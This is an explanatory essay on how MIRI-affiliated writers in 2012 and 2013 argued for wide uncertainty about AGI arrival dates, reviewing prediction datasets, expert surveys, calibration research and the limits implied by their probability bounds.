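# Early MIRI arguments for wide uncertainty about when AGI will arrive

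## What were forecasters trying to predict in 2012, and what did they have to go on?

In 2012 and 2013, writers connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research nonprofit in California, published three texts on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. By AGI they meant a system that matches or exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, though they often wrote "AI". A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. No AGI existed at the time, and researchers did not agree on how to build one. Using different arguments, the writers concluded that a careful person should spread probability over many decades rather than settle on a date.

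Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January 2013. Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two organizations wanted to avoid confusion. MIRI's mission was "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", so the date such intelligence arrived would determine how long its staff had to prepare.

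Yudkowsky was also the author of a long series of blog posts on rationality, and much of the institute's way of talking about probability goes back to them. Luke Muehlhauser came to the institute as an intern in April 2011 and ran it as executive director from that November until 2015. Anna Salamon worked there as a researcher. Benja Fallenstein was a MIRI research associate, and Alex Mennen was a student at the University of California, Berkeley. The three texts are:

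- "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" (2012), a review by Muehlhauser and Salamon for an academic volume that Springer published in April 2013. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, had sketched an earlier version, in which they wrote only that broadly human-level AI "may be created" this century.
- *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay that Muehlhauser posted on MIRI's blog on 15 May 2013, in a week when several journalists had offered dates of their own.
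- "Predicting AGI: What Can We Say When We Know So Little?", a working paper by Fallenstein and Mennen, which MIRI (2013) announced on 1 December 2013. They tried to estimate when researchers would first see clearly how much work remained, a stage they called taxiing.

### The vocabulary of a forecast

A forecast of when AGI will arrive assigns probabilities to a range of dates. Suppose that in 2012 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2150, and keeps the last 10% for later dates and for never. The full set of these probabilities, with one for every year, is the forecaster's arrival distribution. The median date is 2060, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The years from 2030 to 2150 form an 80% credible interval, which means the forecaster sees an 80% chance that AGI will arrive in that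 period.

Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. If they give 80% intervals on a hundred unrelated questions, about eighty of the intervals should contain the true answer. If only fifty do, the intervals are too narrow. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can build up a record of predicting it. Forecasters can only be tested on other questions, and their calibration on those may not carry over to AGI.

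A prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. A forecaster in 2012 might have given AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 40% chance of arriving between then and 2060. Those probabilities are part of the forecaster's prior. If 2030 ends without AGI, the forecaster removes the 10% and rescales the remaining 90% to total 100%. The chance of AGI by 2060 is then 40/90, or about 44%, so the median date moves past 2060.

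### What people had predicted

In 2012, the largest body of evidence about AGI forecasts was a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analyzed the 95 predictions that gave a timeline.

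Few of the predictors had stated a median date, so Armstrong assigned one to each. He used the midpoint if someone gave a range, the year itself if someone gave a 50% chance of AI by that year, and the median expert's date for a poll. If someone had predicted superintelligence, or only partial AI, he used that date without correcting it. He also had to decide how to read phrases such as "within thirty years", which can mean a range or an end date. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, later reworked the same collection as the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which includes the example of one person who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years". The two probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule can put them fifty years apart. Armstrong's procedure also discarded whatever predictors had said about their own uncertainty, so the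 95 dates show how much people differed from one another but not how unsure each of them was.

Predictions commonly differed by fifty years, even among people classed as experts, and seven fell after 2100. If two specialists are fifty years apart, at least one of them is badly wrong, and an outsider has no good way to tell which. Armstrong and Sotala took this disagreement as strong evidence that the experts were not predicting well. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that although many individual predictions must be inaccurate, the spread of all of them together may still be informative.

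Some of the disagreement may have been about definitions rather than dates. The researcher Pei Wang, for example, took "roughly as good as humans" to mean an AI that processes information on the same principles as people do, while Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, preferred to ask when machines could do around 80% of human jobs. When a listener asked about definitions at the Singularity Summit in October 2012, Armstrong answered that he had kept every prediction that was roughly about AGI, because there were too few to divide up (Armstrong 2012, *How We're Predicting AI*).

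People also remembered that about a third of the predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction, whether the predictor was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. If forecasters had been converging on a real date, the predicted wait should have shrunk as the decades passed. Armstrong and Sotala found much the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, which made them suspect that recent forecasters were repeating earlier errors. A popular explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the work sound relevant and far enough off that nobody will hold the predictor to it. The data cannot confirm that motive. The comparison includes only 15 failed predictions, most predictions in the full set were made within twenty years of one another, and two thirds fall outside the cluster. Armstrong and Sotala did find evidence against a rival explanation, that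 people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts before they looked at the numbers. Psychologists who study expertise had found that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and on problems they can break into parts. AGI forecasting has almost none of these features. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind, which is a large amount of familiar work, from insight, which is a new idea. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, such as making a video game, but they cannot predict when someone will have an insight. Mathematicians, for example, seldom tried to predict when the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous open problem, would be proved.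 Many AGI forecasts extrapolated when computers would match the brain's speed, which is a forecast of grind, and ignored what anyone would have to discover to use that speed.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, with 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts in the range from 16 to 25 years. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this comparison came from a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and the 62 "experts" were the entries labeled as resting on expert authority. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction but replied that the other reasons for doubt were still valid, because experts disagreed widely,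 many past predictions had failed, and the research on expertise was unaffected. In 2012 and 2013, however, readers believed the result, and it made expert opinion look less useful than the data warranted.

Properly sorting the predictors does reveal differences between groups. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and doubtful entries, added a few predictions, and ended with 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers who worked specifically on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups were small, with 13 and 16 people. The AGI researchers may have been more optimistic, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make it their career, or they may have known more about the work. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteered a prediction in public tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

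### What experts answered when somebody asked them

A survey reaches people who would not have published a prediction unprompted. Between November 2012 and May 2013, the Oxford philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the same questions to four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They avoided the term AGI and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a somewhat lower bar than matching people in virtually every domain. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine.

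| Group | Replies | 10% (median) | 50% (median) | 90% (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

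The combined medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 became the figures that people quoted. The 2040 figure depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers and had a median of 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. The averages were far later than the medians (2081 for the 50% mark) because respondents could pick any year from 2012 to 5000, so an answer could be at most 28 years earlier than the 2040 median but many centuries later. Müller and Bostrom also left out respondents who ticked "never". At the 90% mark, 28 people did, and counting them would have pushed the median beyond 2075.

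The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part, writing that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To see whether sceptics had stayed away, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to tell. They presented the survey's results as a measure of perception, not as well-founded predictions.

The survey shows what specialists thought in those years, but the MIRI writers did not have the published version, since a short account came out in 2014 and the full paper in 2016. Smaller polls had been done earlier. At a conference in Oxford in 2011, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 replies with a median date of 2050. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace's 2014 notes for a reading group, lists the poll's 10% and 90% medians as 2028 and 2150, more than a century apart. Attendees at a 2006 Dartmouth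 College meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research gave very different answers. Of those who voted, 41% thought that machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% chose "never".

### Refusing, spreading and postponing

Someone who looks at this record may decide to give no probability at all. In the comments under Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions*, one reader proposed treating all the predictions as noise and so basing no decisions on arguments about future AI. Another commenter objected that this is itself a decision about AI. Someone who claims to have no opinion but plans as if AGI will never matter acts just like someone who thinks it very unlikely.

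Yudkowsky had discussed the same habit in a blog post called *I don't know*. If somebody asks how many apples are on a tree that neither person has seen, he would rather answer "10 to 1000" than "I don't know". He can give that range without knowing anything about the particular tree, because everybody knows enough about trees in general to rule out a million apples.

A wide probability distribution over AGI arrival dates need not be a late one. Suppose one forecaster has a median of 2060 and an 80% interval from 2030 to 2150. This forecaster is uncertain, while a second with the same median and an interval from 2055 to 2065 is very sure. A third, with a median of 2150 and an interval from 2140 to 2160, is just as sure as the second but expects a long wait. The first forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, while the third gives it almost no chance.

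At the 2012 Singularity Summit, an audience member asked Armstrong whether more uncertainty meant that people should expect AGI later than they commonly did. Armstrong said that the uncertainty should grow in both directions, since a crucial insight might arrive the next day. His own 80% estimate, which he called not fully formalized, was 5 to 100 years, or roughly 2017 to 2112. He supported this wide range by pointing to the best timeline work he knew of, which concerned whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain and running a model of it on a computer). Researchers had broken that task into stages and argued that it needed mostly laborious work, but when Sandberg simulated the arrival date, the results spread over the entire century. Armstrong saw no reason for forecasts with weaker support to be any narrower.

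## Why did the 2012 review reject confidence in either direction?

Armstrong's range of 5 to 100 years was a rough personal estimate. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued for wide uncertainty at more length in the second section of "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", which asked whether people should expect AGI within a century. They reviewed the methods people had used to predict when AGI would arrive and found a fault in each. They then listed developments that could slow or speed up progress, and concluded that nobody should be 90% sure either that AGI would arrive this century or that it would not.

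Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that researchers did not know what it would take to build an AGI from scratch, so they could not know what groundwork it needed or how long that would take. They thought people easily overlook this because nearly everyone is overconfident, giving their opinions a higher probability than their record justifies. In the studies they cited, weather forecasters were an exception. Experts in other fields often did little better than chance, and simple statistical formulas beat them. Muehlhauser and Salamon inferred that anyone with a gut feeling about when AGI would arrive was probably wrong.

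*Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983) describes a typical experiment on overconfidence. The researchers gave 175 people fifty general-knowledge questions with two answers each. The participants chose an answer to every question, sorted the questions into piles by how sure they felt, and gave each pile a probability of being right. Their average confidence was about 72%, but they answered only about 60% of the questions correctly. When they said they were certain, they were wrong about one time in five. The researchers had hoped that sorting would make people think harder about how much they knew, but it made almost no difference.

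### The faults in each method

Pooling experts' gut feelings may not help much if gut feelings are unreliable. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that formal methods of gathering expert judgments had not proved useful for long-range forecasting, and that few people had tried using prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes, to forecast technology. The predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analyzed support these doubts. The meaning of "little better than chance" is less clear for AGI. Random guesses among three possible election results will be right about a third of the time, but there is no comparable score for guessing a date between next year and never.

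Other forecasters had based their predictions on hardware. In a 1993 essay, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, apparently from estimates of when computers would match the raw processing power of the brain. In a 2003 reprint of the essay, Vinge acknowledged that the software might still be missing.

Whole brain emulation would avoid this problem, since the software already exists in human brains and engineers would only have to copy it. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore thought emulation was largely an engineering problem and easier to date than other kinds of AGI. They drew on a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, who judged that a copy at the level of neurons and synapses would need somewhat better microscopes, much more automation in scanning and image processing, and a research effort to work out how each neuron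 and synapse functions. The date still depends on how much detail a working copy requires. If engineers had to reproduce the proteins inside each cell, they would need far more computing power than if the network of connections were enough. Even for emulation, the simulated dates Armstrong cited were spread over a century.

An emulated human brain would count as an AGI by Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, so the chance of AGI by 2100 is at least as high as the chance of emulation by 2100. Anyone who gives AGI less than a 10% chance by then must therefore think that emulation and every other approach together have less than a 10% chance of producing it.

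A forecaster can also count the years since the 1956 Dartmouth College conference where AI research got its name. More than fifty years of work had not produced AGI. This seemed to Muehlhauser and Salamon to be strong evidence that AGI would not arrive in the next minute, good evidence that it would not arrive in the next year, and much weaker evidence about the next few decades. They offered a simple coin-toss model of this intuition, but only as a starting point.

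Some people instead ask how many human abilities software can already match and how quickly it is catching up. But nobody knows how to divide human abilities into a list or how much each item matters, and progress may not be steady. Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined somebody tracking an infant's progress in calculus. Early on, the observer might predict that the child won't learn it until the year 3000, but the child then learns it in a spurt at 17. The method could still work if someone found a measure that rose predictably and would reach a known level when AGI arrived. Chess programs had improved fairly regularly for decades, but nobody could name the rating at which to expect AGI.

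The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weak evidence about how hard it was to evolve. People can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion. This bias, which arises because some situations contain nobody to observe them, is called an observation selection effect. It weakens the argument that evolution's history may put an upper limit on how hard it is for engineers to build human-level intelligence, since engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead.

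The last method is to measure research effort rather than years. Muehlhauser and Salamon compared AI research to a man digging a ten-kilometer ditch. At 100 meters a day he will need 100 days, but if 20 more diggers join him, they will finish in under five days, and sooner still with mechanical diggers. A forecaster should likewise estimate how much progress researchers make per unit of effort, and how much effort they will put in over the coming decades. This is better than counting years, but nobody knew how much total progress AGI would require, whereas the digger knows the length of his ditch.

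### What could slow the work or speed it up

Muehlhauser and Salamon did not think that anyone had found a reliable way to forecast technology over such long periods. As a final approach, they considered what might change the pace of AI research. They named four factors that could slow it:

- Computer chips might stop improving at the rate known as Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.
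- Researchers may already have made the easy discoveries, so that each new one takes more effort than the last.
- A war, an economic collapse or a natural disaster could bring science almost to a halt.
- People might decide not to build machines more powerful than themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter considered this the most likely obstacle.

Their list of accelerating factors was longer. Even if Moore's law ended, computers would probably be far more powerful in a few decades than in 2012, which would let researchers run existing methods faster and test many more new ones. Larger datasets would also help, since speech recognition and machine translation had advanced most by using huge sets of human transcriptions and translations. AI researchers had already borrowed useful ideas from neuroscience and psychology, and could expect to find more there.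 The number of scientists was growing, especially in China and India, and they had better tools. Companies would want to replace workers with cheaper machines. And once AGI seemed within reach, governments and companies might race to build it first.

Muehlhauser and Salamon gave figures from computer chess to show the effect of better algorithms. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. In 2003 Deep Junior played at the same level using 0.015 trillion. Programmers had cut the computation needed by a factor of 100 in six years, while a doubling every two years would have improved hardware only eightfold. The example is good evidence that programmers can greatly reduce the computation a working method needs, but it is weaker evidence about AGI because nobody had a working method for AGI to improve.

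### Between 10% and 90%

Muehlhauser and Salamon concluded that any prediction must have wide error bars. They thought it misguided to be 90% confident that AGI would arrive in the coming century, because AI had a history of confident predictions that failed and several things could slow the work. They thought it equally wrong to be 90% confident that AGI would not arrive by the century's end, because AI had already passed many benchmarks that once looked difficult, several factors could speed up progress, and emulation might turn out to be fairly straightforward engineering. They inferred a "significant probability" of AGI this century. They admitted that this was not a scientific claim, because technological forecasting was not advanced enough to support one, but considered it reasonable.

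Some scientists would have taken that admission as a reason to drop the subject. *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, by the applied mathematician David Sumpter (2013), criticizes a related book by Muehlhauser about the intelligence explosion, the idea that human-level AI would quickly lead to far more capable systems. Sumpter imagines someone in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago seeing a chariot and predicting railways and flying machines that drop bombs. The prediction comes true, but Sumpter thinks the neighbors are right to call it nonsense, because a chariot is nowhere near enough evidence for it. A four-wheeled wagon is a much better prediction, and people can build one and see whether it works.

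Muehlhauser and Salamon had tried to avoid this mistake. They wrote that they would look at outcomes that could come about in many ways, instead of telling detailed stories about the future. A prediction of bombers is improbable because so many particular things have to happen. AGI by 2100 could come from brain emulation, from a design that its programmers fully understand, or from a patchwork that nobody fully understands. Each route might be unlikely, while the chance that at least one succeeds is substantial. This defense is weaker if all the routes share an obstacle, such as a long halt in science.

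Sumpter's colleague Olle Häggström, who had published the post on his blog, replied the next day in *No nonsense* (Häggström 2013). He took Sumpter to be arguing that an intelligence explosion must be much less probable than a robot that stays upright in a gust of wind, because it is much harder to achieve. Häggström objected that difficulty is not the same as improbability. Running a half marathon is many times harder than running its first 500 meters, but he had finished the same race all 16 times he ran it, and he put his chances in the next one at about 97% for finishing and 99.5% for reaching 500 meters. He also pointed out that a probability can be hard to estimate without being small.

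In the comments, Sumpter said he had not meant that the event was unlikely, only that he had no way to choose a model. A forecaster might start from bioengineering, Moore's law or programs that play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and each model would contain many quantities that nobody could measure. Some models would predict an intelligence explosion and others would not. Muehlhauser and Salamon could have accepted nearly all of this, but they held that uncertainty does not excuse anyone from making a prediction.

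The 2012 review rejected both 90% confidence that AGI will arrive by 2100 and 90% confidence that it won't. Since 90% confidence that it won't arrive means a 10% chance that it will, the two rejections together only put the probability of AGI by 2100 between 10% and 90%. This is much looser than it sounds, because it doesn't limit how that probability is spread over the century. For example, someone in 2012 could have given AGI an 80% chance of arriving in 2045, a 5% chance of arriving in some other year before 2100, and a 15% chance of arriving later or never. That forecast is absurdly precise about the year, but its 85% total for the century is within the review's limits.

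The limits also allow very different median dates. In the simplest case, the hazard rate (the chance per year that AGI arrives if it has not arrived yet) is constant. From 2012 to 2100 is 88 years.

| Chance of AGI by 2100 | Hazard rate | Chance by 2030 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12% a year | 2% | about 2590 |
| 90% | 2.6% a year | 38% | about 2038 |

Two forecasters, one just inside each limit, would both agree with Muehlhauser and Salamon, even though one expects AGI within a working lifetime and the other hardly expects it at all. To support wide uncertainty over many decades, this part of their chapter would also need to argue for how the probability is distributed, and it doesn't.

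### How much wider should a forecast be?

Research on overconfidence is not enough on its own to justify rejecting confidence in either direction. In many of the quizzes that Fischhoff and colleagues reviewed, people's stated confidence rose from 50% to 100% while their accuracy rose only from 50% to about 80%. If that relation is a straight line, a person who says 90% should say 74%. This correction would pull every confident forecast of whether AGI will arrive by 2100 toward 50%, and it would do the same to forecasts for 2050. A forecaster who ended up near 50% for both dates would leave almost no chance of AGI arriving between them, and nobody has a reason to believe that.

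The size of the error also depends on how hard the task is. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and Fischhoff and colleagues warned that someone who learns to be less sure on a hard task may overcorrect on an easier one. Predicting when AGI will arrive is surely hard, but no quiz can measure how much harder it is than answering general-knowledge questions. The research is therefore a reason to widen a narrow forecast, but it doesn't establish by how much.

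In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Failed predictions like this are strong evidence against 90% confidence in AGI within twenty years, but weaker evidence against 90% confidence in AGI within a century. AI research was only 56 years old in 2012, so no researcher's hundred-year prediction had had time to fail.

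The physicist Michael Nielsen had already chosen the same limits in a January 2011 blog post, *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, which Muehlhauser and Salamon cited in a footnote. He put the chance of human-level AI within a hundred years between 10% and 90%, and could imagine a reasonable sceptic who said 20%. He thought that saying 1% would require a deep understanding of how human thought works and how it differs from what computers do, which nobody had. Saying 99% would require being sure that no unknown obstacle lay ahead and that civilization would not suffer a major setback.

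Several of Nielsen's readers objected that his method gives roughly the same range to any claim that people can argue about. One reader pointed out that the answer depends on how many steps a forecaster chooses to count. AGI within a century might require someone to find a workable design, someone to build it, and no disaster to intervene first. If each step in turn has a chance between 10% and 90%, the chance of all three is between 0.1% and 73%. A forecaster who knows no more than before can now arrive at a probability that Nielsen had called unreasonable.

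Nielsen answered that forecasters have to check whether the results of such a calculation make sense. Suppose someone adds four steps between the invention of human-level machines and their free use, and gives each an even chance. The machines then have only a one in sixteen chance of ever operating freely. Hardly any important technology has stayed locked away for long, so those even chances must be too low. This is a good answer, but it relies on knowledge of how technologies spread, so modesty about one's own knowledge is not enough to justify the limits of 10% and 90%.

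The lower limit also depends on nobody having shown why AGI should be impossible or very distant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, thought that this kind of argument gets weaker the further ahead people look. An engineer who plans to finish a machine next year can name most of what might go wrong. Over a century, both the serious obstacles and the shortcuts may be ones that nobody has thought of yet.

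Muehlhauser and Salamon's lists of slowing and accelerating factors have a related weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fischhoff and colleagues described, people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely after they had to write down reasons for and against their answers. The researchers were unsure why. Writing down objections might help people see how much they know, or people might take the instruction as a hint to lower their stated confidence. A reader who becomes less sure after reading the two lists could be doing so for either reason.

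Several of the factors also count the same uncertainty twice. The possible end of Moore's law is on one list and more powerful hardware is on the other, but both are about how fast computers will improve. Harder discoveries and a growing number of scientists both affect how quickly researchers find new ideas. Reluctance to build AGI and the race to build it first both concern what people will want. A long project can also face some risks that would speed it up and others that would delay it, and still finish close to schedule if each risk is small.

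To turn the lists into a range of dates, a forecaster has to estimate how much the factors would change the pace of progress. Suppose the remaining work would have taken fifty years at the pace of 2012. If the factors could at most halve or double that pace, AGI would arrive between 2037 and 2112. If they could change it by a factor of five either way, the range would be 2022 to 2262. Muehlhauser and Salamon estimated neither the amount of work left nor how far the pace might change, so a reader who accepts every item on both lists still cannot tell which range to use.

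## What did "When Will AI Be Created?" add in 2013?

Muehlhauser returned to the question in "When Will AI Be Created?", a May 2013 essay on MIRI's blog, after several writers had made predictions, including Moshe Vardi, the editor of a widely read computer science magazine. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* thought machines would be as smart as humans by 2040, and Karl Smith at *Forbes* and a writer signing as "M.S." at *The Economist* roughly agreed.

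As Katja Grace summarized the essay in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Muehlhauser concluded that nobody should be confident that AGI was less than 30 years away (before 2043) or more than 100 years away (after 2113). He did not offer a rival date, but by that standard nobody should have been confident of Drum's date of 2040.

### Why experts and trends could not settle the date

According to Grace, informed people's estimates ranged from a few decades to a thousand years. Muehlhauser referred readers to a recorded conversation between Yudkowsky and Scott Aaronson. Aaronson knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but said that his uncertainty about the date was "in the exponent", meaning that he could not tell whether the wait would be tens, hundreds or thousands of years. He later wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that he had been wrong.

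Muehlhauser suspected that surveys of experts were of little use because they reached too many optimists. Someone who expects AGI soon is more likely to work on it, attend conferences about it and answer a questionnaire than someone who expects it in 500 years. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers expect AGI before 2050 and 60 expect it later. If 30 of the optimists reply but only 20 of the others do, 60% of the replies will give a date before 2050, though only 40% of the researchers expect AGI by then. A bigger survey would have the same bias as long as optimists replied at a higher rate.

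He also pointed to the research on expertise that Armstrong and Sotala had used, which suggests that experts are bad at this kind of prediction. Grace noted that this research identifies features that make a task hard to predict, but doesn't measure how much harder AGI is to predict than other subjects, or how accurate anyone should expect a forecast to be. She suggested starting from a rough idea of how well people predict other things and adjusting it downward.

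One reader of her post compared AGI forecasters with bank analysts. People collect economists' forecasts for the next month or quarter and track who does well, but hardly anyone tracks their long-term forecasts, and the reader had never seen an explicit one that looked more than ten years ahead. Another commenter questioned whether AI researchers were the right experts, since a person can bake excellent cakes without knowing where the cake industry is heading. A third reader replied that nobody seemed to be good at predicting this sort of thing, and that a professional forecaster who knew little about AI would be too handicapped to help.

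Extrapolating computer hardware trends is an alternative to relying on expert opinion, but it leaves out software, which AGI also needs and which Muehlhauser considered a substantial bottleneck. Hardware improves at a fairly steady rate that is easy to measure. Software progress is less smooth, and researchers have trouble finding a good measure of it.

A reader of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* added that software projects are famous for running late, even when nobody has to invent new mathematics. This is a reason to doubt a researcher's schedule for building a particular AGI design. It gives less reason to doubt a forecast that doesn't rely on any particular design, because there is no schedule to miss. Muehlhauser's last point was that something might disrupt a trend that had been reliable so far, and he named several of the same events as in 2012, including the end of Moore's law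 and the collapse of society.

### What the 30-year and 100-year limits allow

The limits depend on how sure someone must be to count as "confident". If the threshold is 70%, a forecaster must give AGI less than a 70% chance of arriving by 2043 and more than a 30% chance of arriving by 2113.

Someone in 2013 who gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2018 would have been within these limits, with a median date less than five years away. So would someone who gave it a 35% chance by 2113 and thought it would otherwise take many centuries, or someone with Aaronson's kind of uncertainty. If the wait is equally likely to be 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years, or 1,000 to 10,000 years, the chance that it is more than 100 years is 67%, just under the threshold. If the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range, the median wait is about 316 years.

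Like the limits in the 2012 review, these allow an absurdly precise forecast, such as a 99% chance that AGI will arrive in 2075. A constant hazard rate rules out such forecasts because it spreads the probability smoothly over time. The range of possible medians then depends mostly on the threshold.

| Threshold for "confident" | Chance of AGI by 2043 | Chance of AGI by 2113 | Median date, if the hazard rate is constant |
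|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 50% | over 50% | 2043 to 2113 |
| 70% | under 70% | over 30% | about 2030 to 2207 |
| 90% | under 90% | over 10% | about 2022 to 2671 |

The limits directly determine the range of possible medians only at 50%, where the range in the table holds whether or not the hazard rate is constant. At 70%, forecasters who assume a constant hazard rate can have medians more than 170 years apart.

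The essay's limits are still an advance on the 2012 review, which considered only the chance of AGI by 2100. Muehlhauser added a limit on confident claims about the next 30 years. If the threshold for "confident" is 70%, he was also stricter about late dates. Nielsen considered it reasonable for a sceptic to give AGI a 20% chance within a hundred years, which means being 80% sure that it will take longer. That view is compatible with the 2012 review, but it conflicts with the 2013 essay unless "confident" means more than 80% sure.

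The review can be the stricter of the two texts about early dates. A constant hazard rate of 4% a year gives AGI just under a 70% chance of arriving by 2043 and about a 97% chance by 2100, which is more than the review allowed. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate and accepts both texts must have a median between about 2039 and 2207. This range is narrower than either text alone requires, but it still includes both Drum's date and dates beyond the lifetime of anyone alive in 2013.

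Hardly any of the available surveys conflicted with the essay's limits. Grace listed a poll at a 2009 conference on AGI, with medians of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and interviews that began in 2011, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Treating each set of three dates as one person's forecast and interpolating linearly gives a 53% chance of AGI by 2043 for the poll and 59% for the interviews. The same method gives 37% by 2043 and about 75% by 2113 for the 2011 Oxford poll. The limits therefore do little to correct the typical answer from specialists. They conflict with the views of people who were much surer, such as a journalist who was 80% sure of 2040, or the attendees at the 2006 Dartmouth meeting who chose "never", if they were confident about it.

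### Four ways to forecast better

Muehlhauser thought forecasters could go further. He recommended that they state their predictions as numbers, look for signposts, combine many people's judgments, and break complicated questions into simpler ones.

The predictions of May 2013 would have been easier to judge if they had included probabilities. Drum's "by 2040" could mean that AGI is slightly more likely than not to arrive by then, or that it is almost certain to. His forecast was within Muehlhauser's limits if he was 60% sure of it, but not if he was 80% sure. Researchers can also check a forecaster's calibration if they have enough of that person's numerical forecasts on questions that resolve sooner.

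Muehlhauser's example of combining judgments was ACE, a forecasting program run by IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services. Nine days after the essay, in MIRI's *Sign up for DAGGRE to improve science & technology forecasting* (2013), he reported that DAGGRE, a George Mason University team and one of the five in the program, was switching from geopolitics to science and technology. He encouraged readers to take part.

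Averaging forecasts works well when people make unrelated mistakes. If 25 forecasters are each typically wrong by 20 years, and their errors are independent, the average of their dates will typically be wrong by only 4 years, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. If all 25 are also 20 years too optimistic for the same reason, averaging doesn't reduce that error. Muehlhauser distrusted expert surveys because he thought they had this kind of shared error, so he could consistently recommend combining judgments. For averaging to help, the forecasters would have to be less narrowly selected, or someone would have to correct for the selection.

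A signpost is an event from which forecasters could tell whether AGI is coming sooner or later than they had thought. Grace asked, in general form, what it would suggest about the path AI is on if some event did or did not happen by 2030. Suppose a forecaster in 2013 gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The forecaster thinks a certain breakthrough has a 60% chance of happening by 2030 if AGI will arrive by 2050, but only a 20% chance if it will not. If the breakthrough happens by 2030, the probability of AGI by 2050 rises to 0.24/0.36, or 67%. If it does not, the probability falls to 0.16/0.64, or 25%.

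These large changes depend entirely on the gap between 60% and 20%, which the forecaster has to estimate without ever having seen AGI arrive. If the breakthrough were equally likely in both cases, it would be no evidence about the date. This is why chess was a disappointing signpost, since programmers found a way to beat the world champion that didn't require general intelligence. Choosing signposts in advance at least stops people from deciding afterward that whatever happened supports their view.

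The last piece of advice was to replace one hard question with several easier ones. Grace listed some projects that would do this, including a few that Muehlhauser had suggested. Researchers could track the cost of computing, measure how much effort goes into AI research, or run different versions of a program on the same problems to see how much hardware and software each contributed to the improvement. Muehlhauser returned to the subject in a study, updated in 2016, for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organization. He thought it was probably easier to predict what machines would be able to do than how they would do it, because there is more economic incentive to develop an ability than to use any one method. For example, customers who want a cheap translation don't usually care which algorithm produces it.

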